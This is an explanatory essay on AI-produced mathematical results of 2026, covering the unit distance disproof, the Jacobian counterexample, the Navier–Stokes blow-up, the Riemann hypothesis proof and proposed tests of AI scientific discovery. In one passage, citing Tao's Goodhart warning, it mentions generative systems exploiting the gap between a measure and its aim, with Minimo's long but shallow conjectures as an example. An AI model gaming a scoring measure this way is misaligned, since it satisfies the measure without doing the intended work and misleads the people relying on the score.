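These measures matter more as proofs become cheaper. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with a limit of $50 per attempt. The best model on the full set settled 147, at an average of $10 per success. Even if every failed attempt used its full $50, the total would be only about $127 per settled conjecture. With a limit of $200, the best model settled 44% of a random sample of 100.

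Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. Harder problems are also becoming affordable to solve. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the essay based on his congress lecture, Tao (2026) cites a trial of four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems set by mathematicians who knew the answers. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

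Tao argues that if such abilities continue to improve, mathematics will move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". He expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can check, explain and referee them and work them into the standard theory. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that his account begins once a piece of mathematics "already exists as a claim", so all of these bottlenecks come after somebody has posed a problem.

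Zeng and colleagues cite Tao on the abundance of proofs and add that "conjecture scarcity" makes it more important to discover good conjectures at scale. This seems right as long as the stress is on "good". MECA's hundred conjectures and the thousands in the encyclopedia show that open statements are plentiful, but few have answers that people want, and the expert attention needed to recognise those few is scarce.

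Automatically scoring how interesting conjectures are would save some of that attention, but Tao's warning about measures applies here too. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and thinks generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it stands for. Minimo's long but shallow conjectures are a small example of this gap.

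### Dwarkesh Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models that had memorised nearly all human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, 2025). Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. Swanson made this kind of connection between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

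Carl reports in *Is AI good for science* that Amodei replied that he wasn't sure but expected larger models to change this. In 2023, the blogger at Marginal Revolution had joked that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them. By February 2025 the blogger found this less clear, and Patel reported receiving no good answers.

Another reply is that people miss connections too. Millions of people looked at maps on which South America and Africa seem to fit together and didn't think of continental drift. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed natural selection. These examples weaken the comparison with a moderately intelligent person, though no person has ever memorized the whole literature.

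The scale of the search may explain more. Adamczewski's experiment included a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, which contains about 113 billion pairs. Checking every pair for a connection would cost over $1.1 billion at one cent per pair. Even if the checker raised a false alarm for only one pair in a million, experts would have about 113,000 false leads to read. Making these connections therefore takes good judgement about which pairs to try, as well as knowledge of the literature. Access to the library did not help the models settle more conjectures, though they may have already learned much of it in training.

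Patel's question is out of date as worded, because the unit distance result came from a model connecting algebraic number theory with plane geometry. Amodei's forecast has held up well, but scaling may not be the only reason, because the models have changed in more than size since 2023. The joke about nobody having asked also seems more apt than it did in 2025, because the model made its connection while working on a problem that people had set.

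Patel's imagined person would notice the cure without anyone setting the problem. PatternMiner and MECA both start from a subject someone has chosen. *AutoDiscovery* comes closer because it receives data without a question, but people still choose the data.

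## Four results of 2026 measured against the milestone

The four best-known AI results of 2026 are proofs or counterexamples that settle old problems. None is a new conjecture, but any of them could rest on an unsuspected connection between fields.

### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart if you place n points in a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from a grid by using a longer distance between its points as the unit. In a grid of whole-number points, a point far enough from the edge has 4 neighbours at distance 1, 8 at distance √5, and 16 at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). Shrinking a large grid so that √65 becomes 1 therefore gives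 about 8n pairs.

In larger grids, a point can have still more neighbours at a single distance, so the count grows a little faster than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. Nobody came close to proving this. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

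On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had refuted the unit distance conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Computational Complexity reports that Lijie Chen ran the model and that Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, though the paper lists no human author. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation.

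The proof starts from the reason the grid works. Each point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In these numbers, called Gaussian integers, 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives the 16 neighbours. Erdős could get more neighbours only by multiplying in more primes like these, but that increases the distance, so the grid has to grow too and most of the gain disappears.

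The AI's proof uses a fixed set of primes and enlarges the number system instead. It replaces the Gaussian integers with a sequence of *number fields*, systems that extend the fractions with solutions of more complicated equations. In a suitable field, a number has f complex coordinates where a Gaussian integer has one, and a single ordinary prime splits into f pairs of factors. The number of choices therefore multiplies every time f increases. Some choices are unusable, but the proof shows that enough remain. The number of points, n, also multiplies with f, so the gain is a fixed power of n. For example, if there were 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each, every point would have roughly n^0.1 neighbours.

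All of this happens in a space of many dimensions, but the problem is about a plane, so the last step keeps one of the f coordinates and drops the rest. This preserves the unit distances because, in the fields the proof uses, a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them.

In the *Remarks*, nine mathematicians give a shorter proof, which they checked themselves. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version in 14,831 lines of Lean. The formal version assumes two older theorems about number fields, whose statements the researchers compared with the original sources by hand.

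#### Verdicts on the unit distance proof

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers called the result a milestone in AI mathematics. According to ScienceAlert, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the subject, "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

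Experts reported three of the four kinds of surprise, and none of them much emphasized the fourth, the date. Noga Alon of Princeton was surprised that the conjecture was false, and most experts had probably believed it. OpenAI says that number theorists knew the tools well but that their relevance to plane geometry was a great surprise. Arul Shankar was impressed by the machine and wrote that such models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

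The method was surprising, but parts of it had precedents. Erdős's grid already relied on Gaussian integers, and Alon had previously remarked that problems of this type are close to deep questions in number theory. Researchers in coding theory and sphere packing had used the same infinite sequences of number fields for decades. Alon and colleagues, however, identify letting the number field grow without limit as a novel ingredient. Gowers thought that many of the necessary ideas were already in print, and that an expert would have needed at most a hint to look them up. The discovery therefore resembles Swanson's work on fish oil, though the remaining steps took far more skill than joining two published findings.

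A second system provides weak support for this reading. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without internet access, arrived at the same central design over 15 rounds. In their 22-page draft, the agents try to prove a bound of the same form. But the people who ran the system already knew that the conjecture was false, and it helps a great deal to know to look for a disproof rather than a proof.

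Human mathematicians quickly built on the proof. Will Sawin simplified the argument by using a single prime, and in a separate paper he showed that δ can be 0.014, up from about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the explicit version in the *Remarks*. Sawin's arrangement still reportedly beats the grid only when there are at least around 10^2,000,000 points. Within a week of the announcement, other researchers adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when asked whether the proof had taught anyone something new about discrete geometry, and expected number theorists to look for more problems of this kind.

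By the tests drawn from moonshine and similar cases, this result links number fields to arrangements of points only inside its proof. The theorem itself mentions only points and distances. A linking conjecture would be a general claim about how number fields govern the best arrangements of points, and the model did not propose one. The link did lead to further results within a week, which few new conjectures do.

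### The Jacobian conjecture

The next result is much easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. A simple example is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

The polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes this map. The question is how to recognise such reversible maps without finding the inverse.

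The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches or shrinks area (or volume, with more inputs) near each point. To compute it for two inputs, you take the slope of each output with respect to each input and combine the four. For F this gives 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point. The map G(x, y) = (x², y) has a determinant of 2x, which varies and is zero when x is zero. G can't be reversed, because it sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

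Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. This is easy to prove with one input, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. With more inputs, no one could prove it for almost 90 years, and in 1998 Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century.

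A counterexample is a single map with a constant nonzero determinant and no polynomial inverse. To verify one over the complex numbers, it is enough to compute the determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output. A student or a standard computer program can do this algebra without knowing how the map was found.

In July, Alpöge posted such a formula on the social network X during the final of the football World Cup. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, he thanked his "close friend Akhil" for asking about the problem and another close friend, Fable, for working on it during the match. Fable is Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so by this account the model found the formula after a person asked the question.

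The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that the counterexample hadn't changed his expectations of what AI can do. He called it a significant achievement, but thought AI should be good at exactly this kind of problem, because there are a great many polynomials and machines can check them far more easily than people can. He also thought that a lone counterexample "tells us essentially nothing", whereas a proof usually explains something.

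Most of the more impressed reactions that The Week collects come from the press. Mashable stressed how many accomplished mathematicians had failed. Fortune wrote of AI closing questions one by one and reaching places where human minds can't follow. That last description doesn't fit this result well, since anyone who knows some algebra can follow the whole check.

Blumberg is right that we learn little mathematics from the formula itself, but his explanation of why a machine found it seems incomplete. Computers could test polynomials for decades before 2026, and there are infinitely many candidates, so something must have guided the model to the right ones. If it was guided by an idea about the structure of such maps, that idea might be worth more than the formula.

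Anyone who believed the conjecture will have been surprised by the answer, and some people were surprised that a machine found it. The conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, and neither Keller's question nor the formula connects that field to another. The result is therefore neither a conjecture that links two fields nor a link found inside a proof.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid that can't be compressed they are

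∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures how sticky the fluid is, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The open question was whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth for ever, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blow-up*. Real water wouldn't reach infinite speed, so a blow-up would show that the equations can stop describing the fluid.

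OpenAI announced in September that its agents had found a blow-up. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #210* (2026), the construction applies a smooth force to fluid at rest, and the velocity grows without bound while the total energy stays finite. The Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem allows a smooth outside force. But Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points out that the better-known question is about fluid without an outside force, and OpenAI's proof leaves that question open.

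#### The 88 hours

On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It had just trained a strong new model, so it set groups of agents to work on all the problems still open. The agents could run code, exchange messages within their groups and search a stored copy of the internet.

Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity (ν = 0). Their result looked promising enough for OpenAI to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. Codex collected useful intermediate findings from each group, and OpenAI added them to the other groups' prompts. In the end, about 10,000 agents were running at once. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens (pieces of words), an average of about 13 million per agent.

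The agents proposed a solution after 88 hours, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Awan suggests that the breakthrough may lie more in having a research workforce of this size than in a flash of genius. That is plausible, but 10,000 agents running a weaker model might have produced only wrong proofs, so the model's quality presumably mattered too.

#### The dispute over credit

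The rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had used Claude and Codex to show that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had put drafts of their work into Codex, and asked whether OpenAI's new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He did not accuse the company, and said he didn't know what its model had done.

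According to Awan, OpenAI later replied that its system could not have learned from or used anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months. It also said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. Awan concludes that there is no basis for saying that OpenAI copied them. That is fair on the available evidence, but most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that rumours about the rival project had prompted the effort.

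The dispute affects how surprising the result should be. Alpöge and Buckmaster had already shown that solutions of closely related equations can blow up under a smooth force. Even without their drafts, knowing that somebody had solved a similar problem was a valuable hint, much as it was for the Gemini agents on unit distances.

#### The state of checking, and the November claim

OpenAI published a 166-page proof with the Lean code. As with any Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches Clay's. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that mathematicians had found shortcomings of this sort in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs, but it doesn't say which ones. At the end of September, Awan was still calling the Navier–Stokes result a proposed solution.

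On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger claim, that solutions to the equations can blow up with no outside force. If it holds, it also settles the forced version as Clay words it, because zero is a smooth force. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, they published before they had finished editing because they feared others would get there first. In late November other mathematicians still had to examine the proof.

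Reports of both results focus on how soon they came and on the role of AI. Neither result connects to a distant field, at least in the published accounts. The September result's question, methods and answer all belong to the study of fluid equations, so it does not bring the milestone any closer, however difficult it was.

### The Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's October manuscripts

The zeta function begins as a sum:

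ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function contains information about the primes. The sum makes sense only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function extends naturally to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, starting with one near ½ + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of these other points have a real part of ½.

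The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the error at a million can't exceed about 550, and the largest errors in counting the primes below x grow roughly like the square root of x. A single zero of the zeta function with a real part of 0.75 would produce errors that grow roughly like x^0.75. At a trillion, that would be an error of about a billion, while the hypothesis allows a few million at most.

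In August, Claude had been asked to settle the hypothesis but had produced only a new partial result about the zeros. Anthropic describes this result as an unintended by-product. Two of its mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined it.

OpenAI made the next advance on 6 October, when it released hundreds of mathematical results together. Understanding AI gives 706 significant results, Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* gives 377, and The Next Web counted 722 papers. Perhaps some results took more than one paper.

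The most important manuscript proves the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis. "Generalised" means the hypothesis covers *L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that track how primes interact with other patterns. "Quasi" means it says the zeros are at least a fixed distance from the line where the real part is 1, but not that they lie on the line where it is ½. Another manuscript rules out *Landau–Siegel zeros*, hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions that would lie extremely close to 1. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that such zeros would have had strange consequences, such as allowing mathematicians to prove the twin prime conjecture.

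Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal found the Landau–Siegel proof more emotional than the quasi-Riemann one because he had spent years attempting it. Others worked on shortening it. Ben Green of Oxford worked out a reformulation in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed no human originality for it. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, cut the proof to three pages. Superinteressante reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University condensed the 49-page quasi-Riemann argument to half a page within weeks. An AI proof can start out much longer than it needs to be.

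The October results that drew wide attention all settle questions that people had already asked, some of them decades earlier. If the manuscripts contain a linking conjecture of the AI's own, it has received less attention than the proofs. This is only moderate evidence that they contain none, because mathematicians first read the manuscripts that answered famous questions, and a new conjecture on an unfamiliar topic would be easy to miss among several hundred papers.

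### The argument Alpöge found with Claude

Alpöge says he began his own work on 6 October, the day OpenAI announced a result about a "Stepanov determinant". He finished on 16 November. In his four-page note, which Zvi quotes at length, he writes that he was steering towards a combination of two quite different ideas that already appeared together in a simplified setting. Judging by the note and later explanations, one is a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, and the other is a way to imitate that method for whole numbers.

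Stepanov's method applies to a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. André Weil proved the key case of that version in the 1940s. That case reduces to counting the points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov's method constructs an auxiliary polynomial that is zero many times over at every one of those points. For instance, (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2, so its zero there has *multiplicity* 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it has a zero of multiplicity 10 at every point of the curve, the curve has at most 100 points.

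The standard test for a zero's multiplicity uses derivatives, and a whole number doesn't have a derivative. Alpöge instead uses a *theta lift*, which turns an automorphic form (a highly symmetric function, of which modular forms are the simplest kind) into another with a different group of symmetries. A chain of these lifts takes the place of multiplicity, and each lift represents one repetition of the zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, so the primes up to a million would need 1,000 successive lifts.

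Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that his account connects the primes with elliptic curves, their extra symmetries (called complex multiplication) and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. Similarly, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,000 can only be zero. In the proof, this conflict between divisibility and size leads to the estimates that produce the ½ in the hypothesis.

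The division of labour is known only in outline, and only from Alpöge's account. He chose the direction, found the setting that matched the simplified one, and left much of the technical work to an unreleased version of Claude, which he says far outpaced him near the end. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who compared the pair to "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

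### Certainty before understanding

The Lean proof fills 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files. Before certifying it on 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib had to rule out two kinds of failure. The first was that the code might prove the wrong statement. Mathlib already contained an expert-reviewed definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's code proves the hypothesis as defined there.

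The second was a fault in the checking. Mint (2026) reports that the checkers included Lean's official kernel, tools by outside developers in other programming languages, and two programs, con-leche and con-ron, that have been formally proven not to accept an incorrect argument. The volunteers also worked from an exported copy with no executable code, in case the original files contained something malicious. After these checks, it is very hard to see how the theorem could be wrong, harder than for most proofs that only people have read.

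Masullo's draft, by contrast, was written by people for people to read, but nobody yet knows whether it is correct. Zvi reports that, by Masullo's account, it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Other mathematicians had been reading it for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it, hours after Alpöge's release.

Experts mainly complained that Alpöge's proof explained nothing. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof didn't answer that at all. Granville called the release garbled. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it. Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing" from it, and compared the method to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the land barren, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. When a person proves a theorem, the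 failed attempts teach them which steps matter and why other routes don't work. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra" of a proof, and a file of Lean code contains very little of it.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, whom Forshaw quotes, goes further. She doubts that the proof is mathematics at all, and compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. But her objection is about what mathematicians do, so it would apply equally to a proof that gave them valuable new insight.

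On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, again with Claude, published a version of the proof that is 99.6% shorter, at 76,000 lines, and another of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read. Two written accounts followed, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed either in full. Both are far shorter than the 250,000 pages that Alpöge first mentioned and newspapers around the world repeated. He later said that number was a joke, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.

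Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, produced the shortest account on 2 December, a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes its "fourth-power criterion". Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). The sample at j⁴ is multiplied by 4j³, roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so that the samples together represent the whole number line. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the total grows more slowly than a certain rate, because even one zero off the critical line would make the sum swing upwards enough to break that limit.

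Holtz's note doesn't prove that the total stays below the limit. She refers readers to the Lean proof for that inequality, which is the hardest part of the argument. The note makes clear what has to be true, but readers still need the chain of theta lifts to see why. Holtz wrote the note with help from ChatGPT, and a different company's model helped with the proof.

The method may have further uses. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of many number fields. Its Lean code assumes three published theorems. An independent check a day later confirmed that the code runs, but somebody still has to check that it states those theorems correctly. The Clay institute hasn't decided whether to pay the million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules predate AI.

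Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, so it can't be a linking conjecture made by an AI. The proof does seem to contain a link of the sort Tao had told Patel to expect. But elliptic curves, theta functions and the zeta function had long been connected to one another, and Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper. The new part appears to be the use of a long chain of lifts in place of multiplicity.

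Claude's proposal for the length of that chain comes closer to the milestone than anything else in the four results. It was presumably, for a short while, a machine's unproved guess about how to carry an idea from polynomials over to whole numbers, and it was right. But by Alpöge's account, he had already connected the two sides, and he and Claude were examining the chain when Claude suggested how long to make it. The link was therefore found inside a proof, and only Alpöge can say how the credit for it is divided.

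## What a comparable discovery in natural science would require

A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but no program can certify a theory of nature, because scientists have to compare its predictions with measurements. Every measurement has some error, and two quite different theories can fit the same data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Tao remarked that something true 99.99% of the time is good enough for most purposes, but that mathematicians care whether it holds in every case. Scientists can never check every case, so they have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the evidence sometimes takes centuries to arrive.

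### Copernicus, Kepler and slow evidence

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the planets move around the Sun. In Ptolemy's older system, the Sun and planets moved around the Earth. Patel points out in *Terence Tao*, the page for his March 2026 interview, that Copernicus's circular orbits gave less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's system. Some historians think the two were about equally accurate, but even if they were, accuracy gave astronomers no reason to switch. An AI system rewarded for accurate predictions would probably have kept Ptolemy's system.

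If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus proposed, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Tycho Brahe, the best observer before the telescope, saw no shift and took this as evidence against Copernicus. His measurements were accurate to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. Friedrich Bessel first measured a shift in 1838, nearly 300 years after Copernicus's book, and it was almost 200 times smaller than an arcminute. Patel thinks the theory survived without this evidence through a mixture of judgement and rules of thumb that nobody can state clearly, let alone build into a training loop.

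In the interview, Tao himself tells the story of Johannes Kepler, who began with a beautiful but mistaken theory. Six planets were known, with five gaps between their orbits, and there are exactly five Platonic solids (the cube and the four other solids whose faces are identical regular polygons). Kepler supposed that one solid fits into each gap, and he put the cube between Saturn and Jupiter. The sphere through a cube's corners is √3, or about 1.73, times as wide as the sphere that touches its faces, so Saturn's orbit should be about 1.73 times as wide as Jupiter's. By modern measurements, the ratio is about 1.83.

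Kepler's scheme was a kind of linking conjecture, joining solid geometry to astronomy. It was precise, and the numbers roughly supported it. But a fit to within 6% is weak evidence, because many formulas would fit equally well. McKay's two numbers, by contrast, were whole numbers that differed by exactly 1, with no measurement error. Kepler could see that his scheme was wrong by about 10% only with Brahe's observations, which Tao describes as ten times more precise than any before them.

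After years of work on the same data, Kepler found that the orbits are ellipses. Later he found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years to go round. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both 3.54. Kepler could not explain this law. Isaac Newton explained it in 1687, almost seventy years later.

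Patel suggested that Kepler was like a language model at high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. Kepler tried odd relationships for twenty years, including musical notes for the planets, and used Brahe's data to find which ones held. Tao agreed that trying many ideas matters but said it needs an equal amount of verification, "otherwise it's slop". He also doubted that generating hypotheses is still the bottleneck in science.

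The comparison works best for Kepler's third law. A modern program would find the law in seconds from the distances and periods of six planets. But someone first had to put the Sun at the center and work out the distances, which was harder. As with the murmurations of elliptic curves, most of the discovery was choosing the right inputs.

As Tao told Fridman, nobody has a million universes to learn from. A program can generate as many games of Go or mathematical problems as needed, but Kepler had only one solar system to study. A computer can simulate a million toy universes with different laws, but whoever writes the simulator decides what kinds of law can occur. A system trained this way might therefore be no better at finding a law of an unfamiliar kind.

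### Hassabis's relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids the long wait. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it did, he would consider it artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match the full range of human thought. He has also asked whether a system could invent Go, which would be much harder for AlphaZero than winning at it.

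General relativity is a good choice because it contains the sort of link Tao described. It describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, which connects the physics of falling bodies to a branch of geometry that Bernhard Riemann had founded in 1854 for other reasons. The link had some precedent, since William Clifford had speculated in 1870 that matter might be a kind of curvature in space. By 1911 Einstein had also published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the system would start with much of the groundwork available.

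The examiners could grade the answer quickly. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and astronomers had known since 1859 that it turns a little more than Newton's theory predicts. In general relativity the extra turn in each orbit, in radians, is

Δφ = 6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit, or 0.1035 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, the amount that was missing. If a system derived this number without having it built in, that would be strong evidence for its theory.

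Passing would show that a machine can propose a deep physical theory from the knowledge of the time, but not that a machine, or anyone else, could recognise such a theory when nobody knows the answer. If the system produced a thousand theories and the examiners picked out the one that matched Einstein's, the examiners would have recognised it, not the system. A fair test would make the system commit to one theory, or at most a few.

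In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance in which light waves were supposed to travel, and found none. Physicists found it hard to recognize what this result meant. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many of them, including Michelson, kept the ether and assumed that its effects were somehow hidden. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it, by just enough to cancel the expected signal. An AI system trained on the texts of 1900 could reasonably have defended Lorentz's explanation.

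Another argument is that current models are the wrong kind of system to pass such a test. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes finding patterns in data (induction) and drawing logical conclusions (deduction) from inventing a new explanation, which philosophers call abduction. A popular theory treats creativity as compression, the search for a short rule that reproduces a lot of data. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, objects that Einstein had very little data to compress. Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, adds that great scientists often had convictions that told them where to look, such as Kepler's belief in the central place of the Sun or Michael Faraday's that nature's forces are one. That seems right, though convictions look more reliable than they are because the successful ones are remembered. Kepler was just as sure of his mistaken idea that the Platonic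 solids determined the spacing of the planets' orbits. The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Zahavy, since he had already granted that AI was mastering formal proof.

### Keeping later knowledge out

A single modern sentence saying that gravity is curved spacetime would ruin the test. Such sentences easily get into a collection of old texts, because a reprint can have a new introduction and a library can record the wrong date for a scan. A human examiner can also give away the answer by asking the right question.

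The opinion article *The Einstein Test* proposes that developers submit a system's design and training procedure before a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough. The system then gets a curated set of everything known before that breakthrough. Developers therefore can't tune the system to one discovery, as they could for relativity now that Hassabis has named it. But the committee needs a large collection of reliably dated texts for whatever breakthrough it picks, and the article describes preparing one as "nontrivial".

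Several groups have trained language models from scratch on old texts. A team at the University of Zurich built a family of models called Ranke-4B, each with four billion weights, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Given a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared about sixty years after its cutoff, talkie could write some very simple ones. In one case it turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing an addition to a subtraction. This is real generalisation, though a very small step. Some later text still leaked into the training data, and an earlier version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

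Michael Hla came closer to Hassabis's test. He trained a small model on texts from before 1900 and described to it some of the experiments that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. In some answers the model stated that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small for meaningful reasoning. The prompts also gave it a lot of help, because Hla could choose the experiments with hindsight. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of experimental results and didn't know which few would overturn their theories.

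Failures are no easier to interpret than successes. Small modern models train on trillions of tokens, far more than talkie had, and the amount of text written before 1931 is fixed. If a model trained only on historical text fails to find relativity, it may be because the model is weak.

### Whether a language model can discover zero

A much simpler experiment gives complete control over what the model has seen. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, June 2026) tests whether a language model that has learned arithmetic without zero can work out how zero behaves.

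The researchers generated 10,000 training problems that add and subtract two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They removed every problem that added or subtracted zero or had zero as its answer. The symbol 0 still appeared as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20, so the model could learn to write it. They then tested the model on problems such as 3 − 3 and 0 + 9 + 7.

The main models had 124 million weights, the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers first trained some of them on English web text, because psychologists have suggested that language helps children form new ideas of number. To keep arithmetic out of this text, they spelled out numbers as words and discarded any documents that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45%.

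None of the models learned to handle zero, whether or not they had been trained on English. Two open models with a billion weights did no better. The researchers then added some problems with zero to the training set. With 64 such problems, the model trained on English solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. It needed about half as many examples as a model not trained on English.

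When the researchers held out each of the other digits in turn, the models struggled with nine, as they had with zero, and did best with digits in the middle of the range. In base 8, where seven is the highest digit, zero and seven were the hardest. The researchers suggest that a model can fill a gap between digits it has seen but struggles to go beyond them. As some early evidence, they found that the model's internal representation of a middle digit resembled those of more of the other digits.

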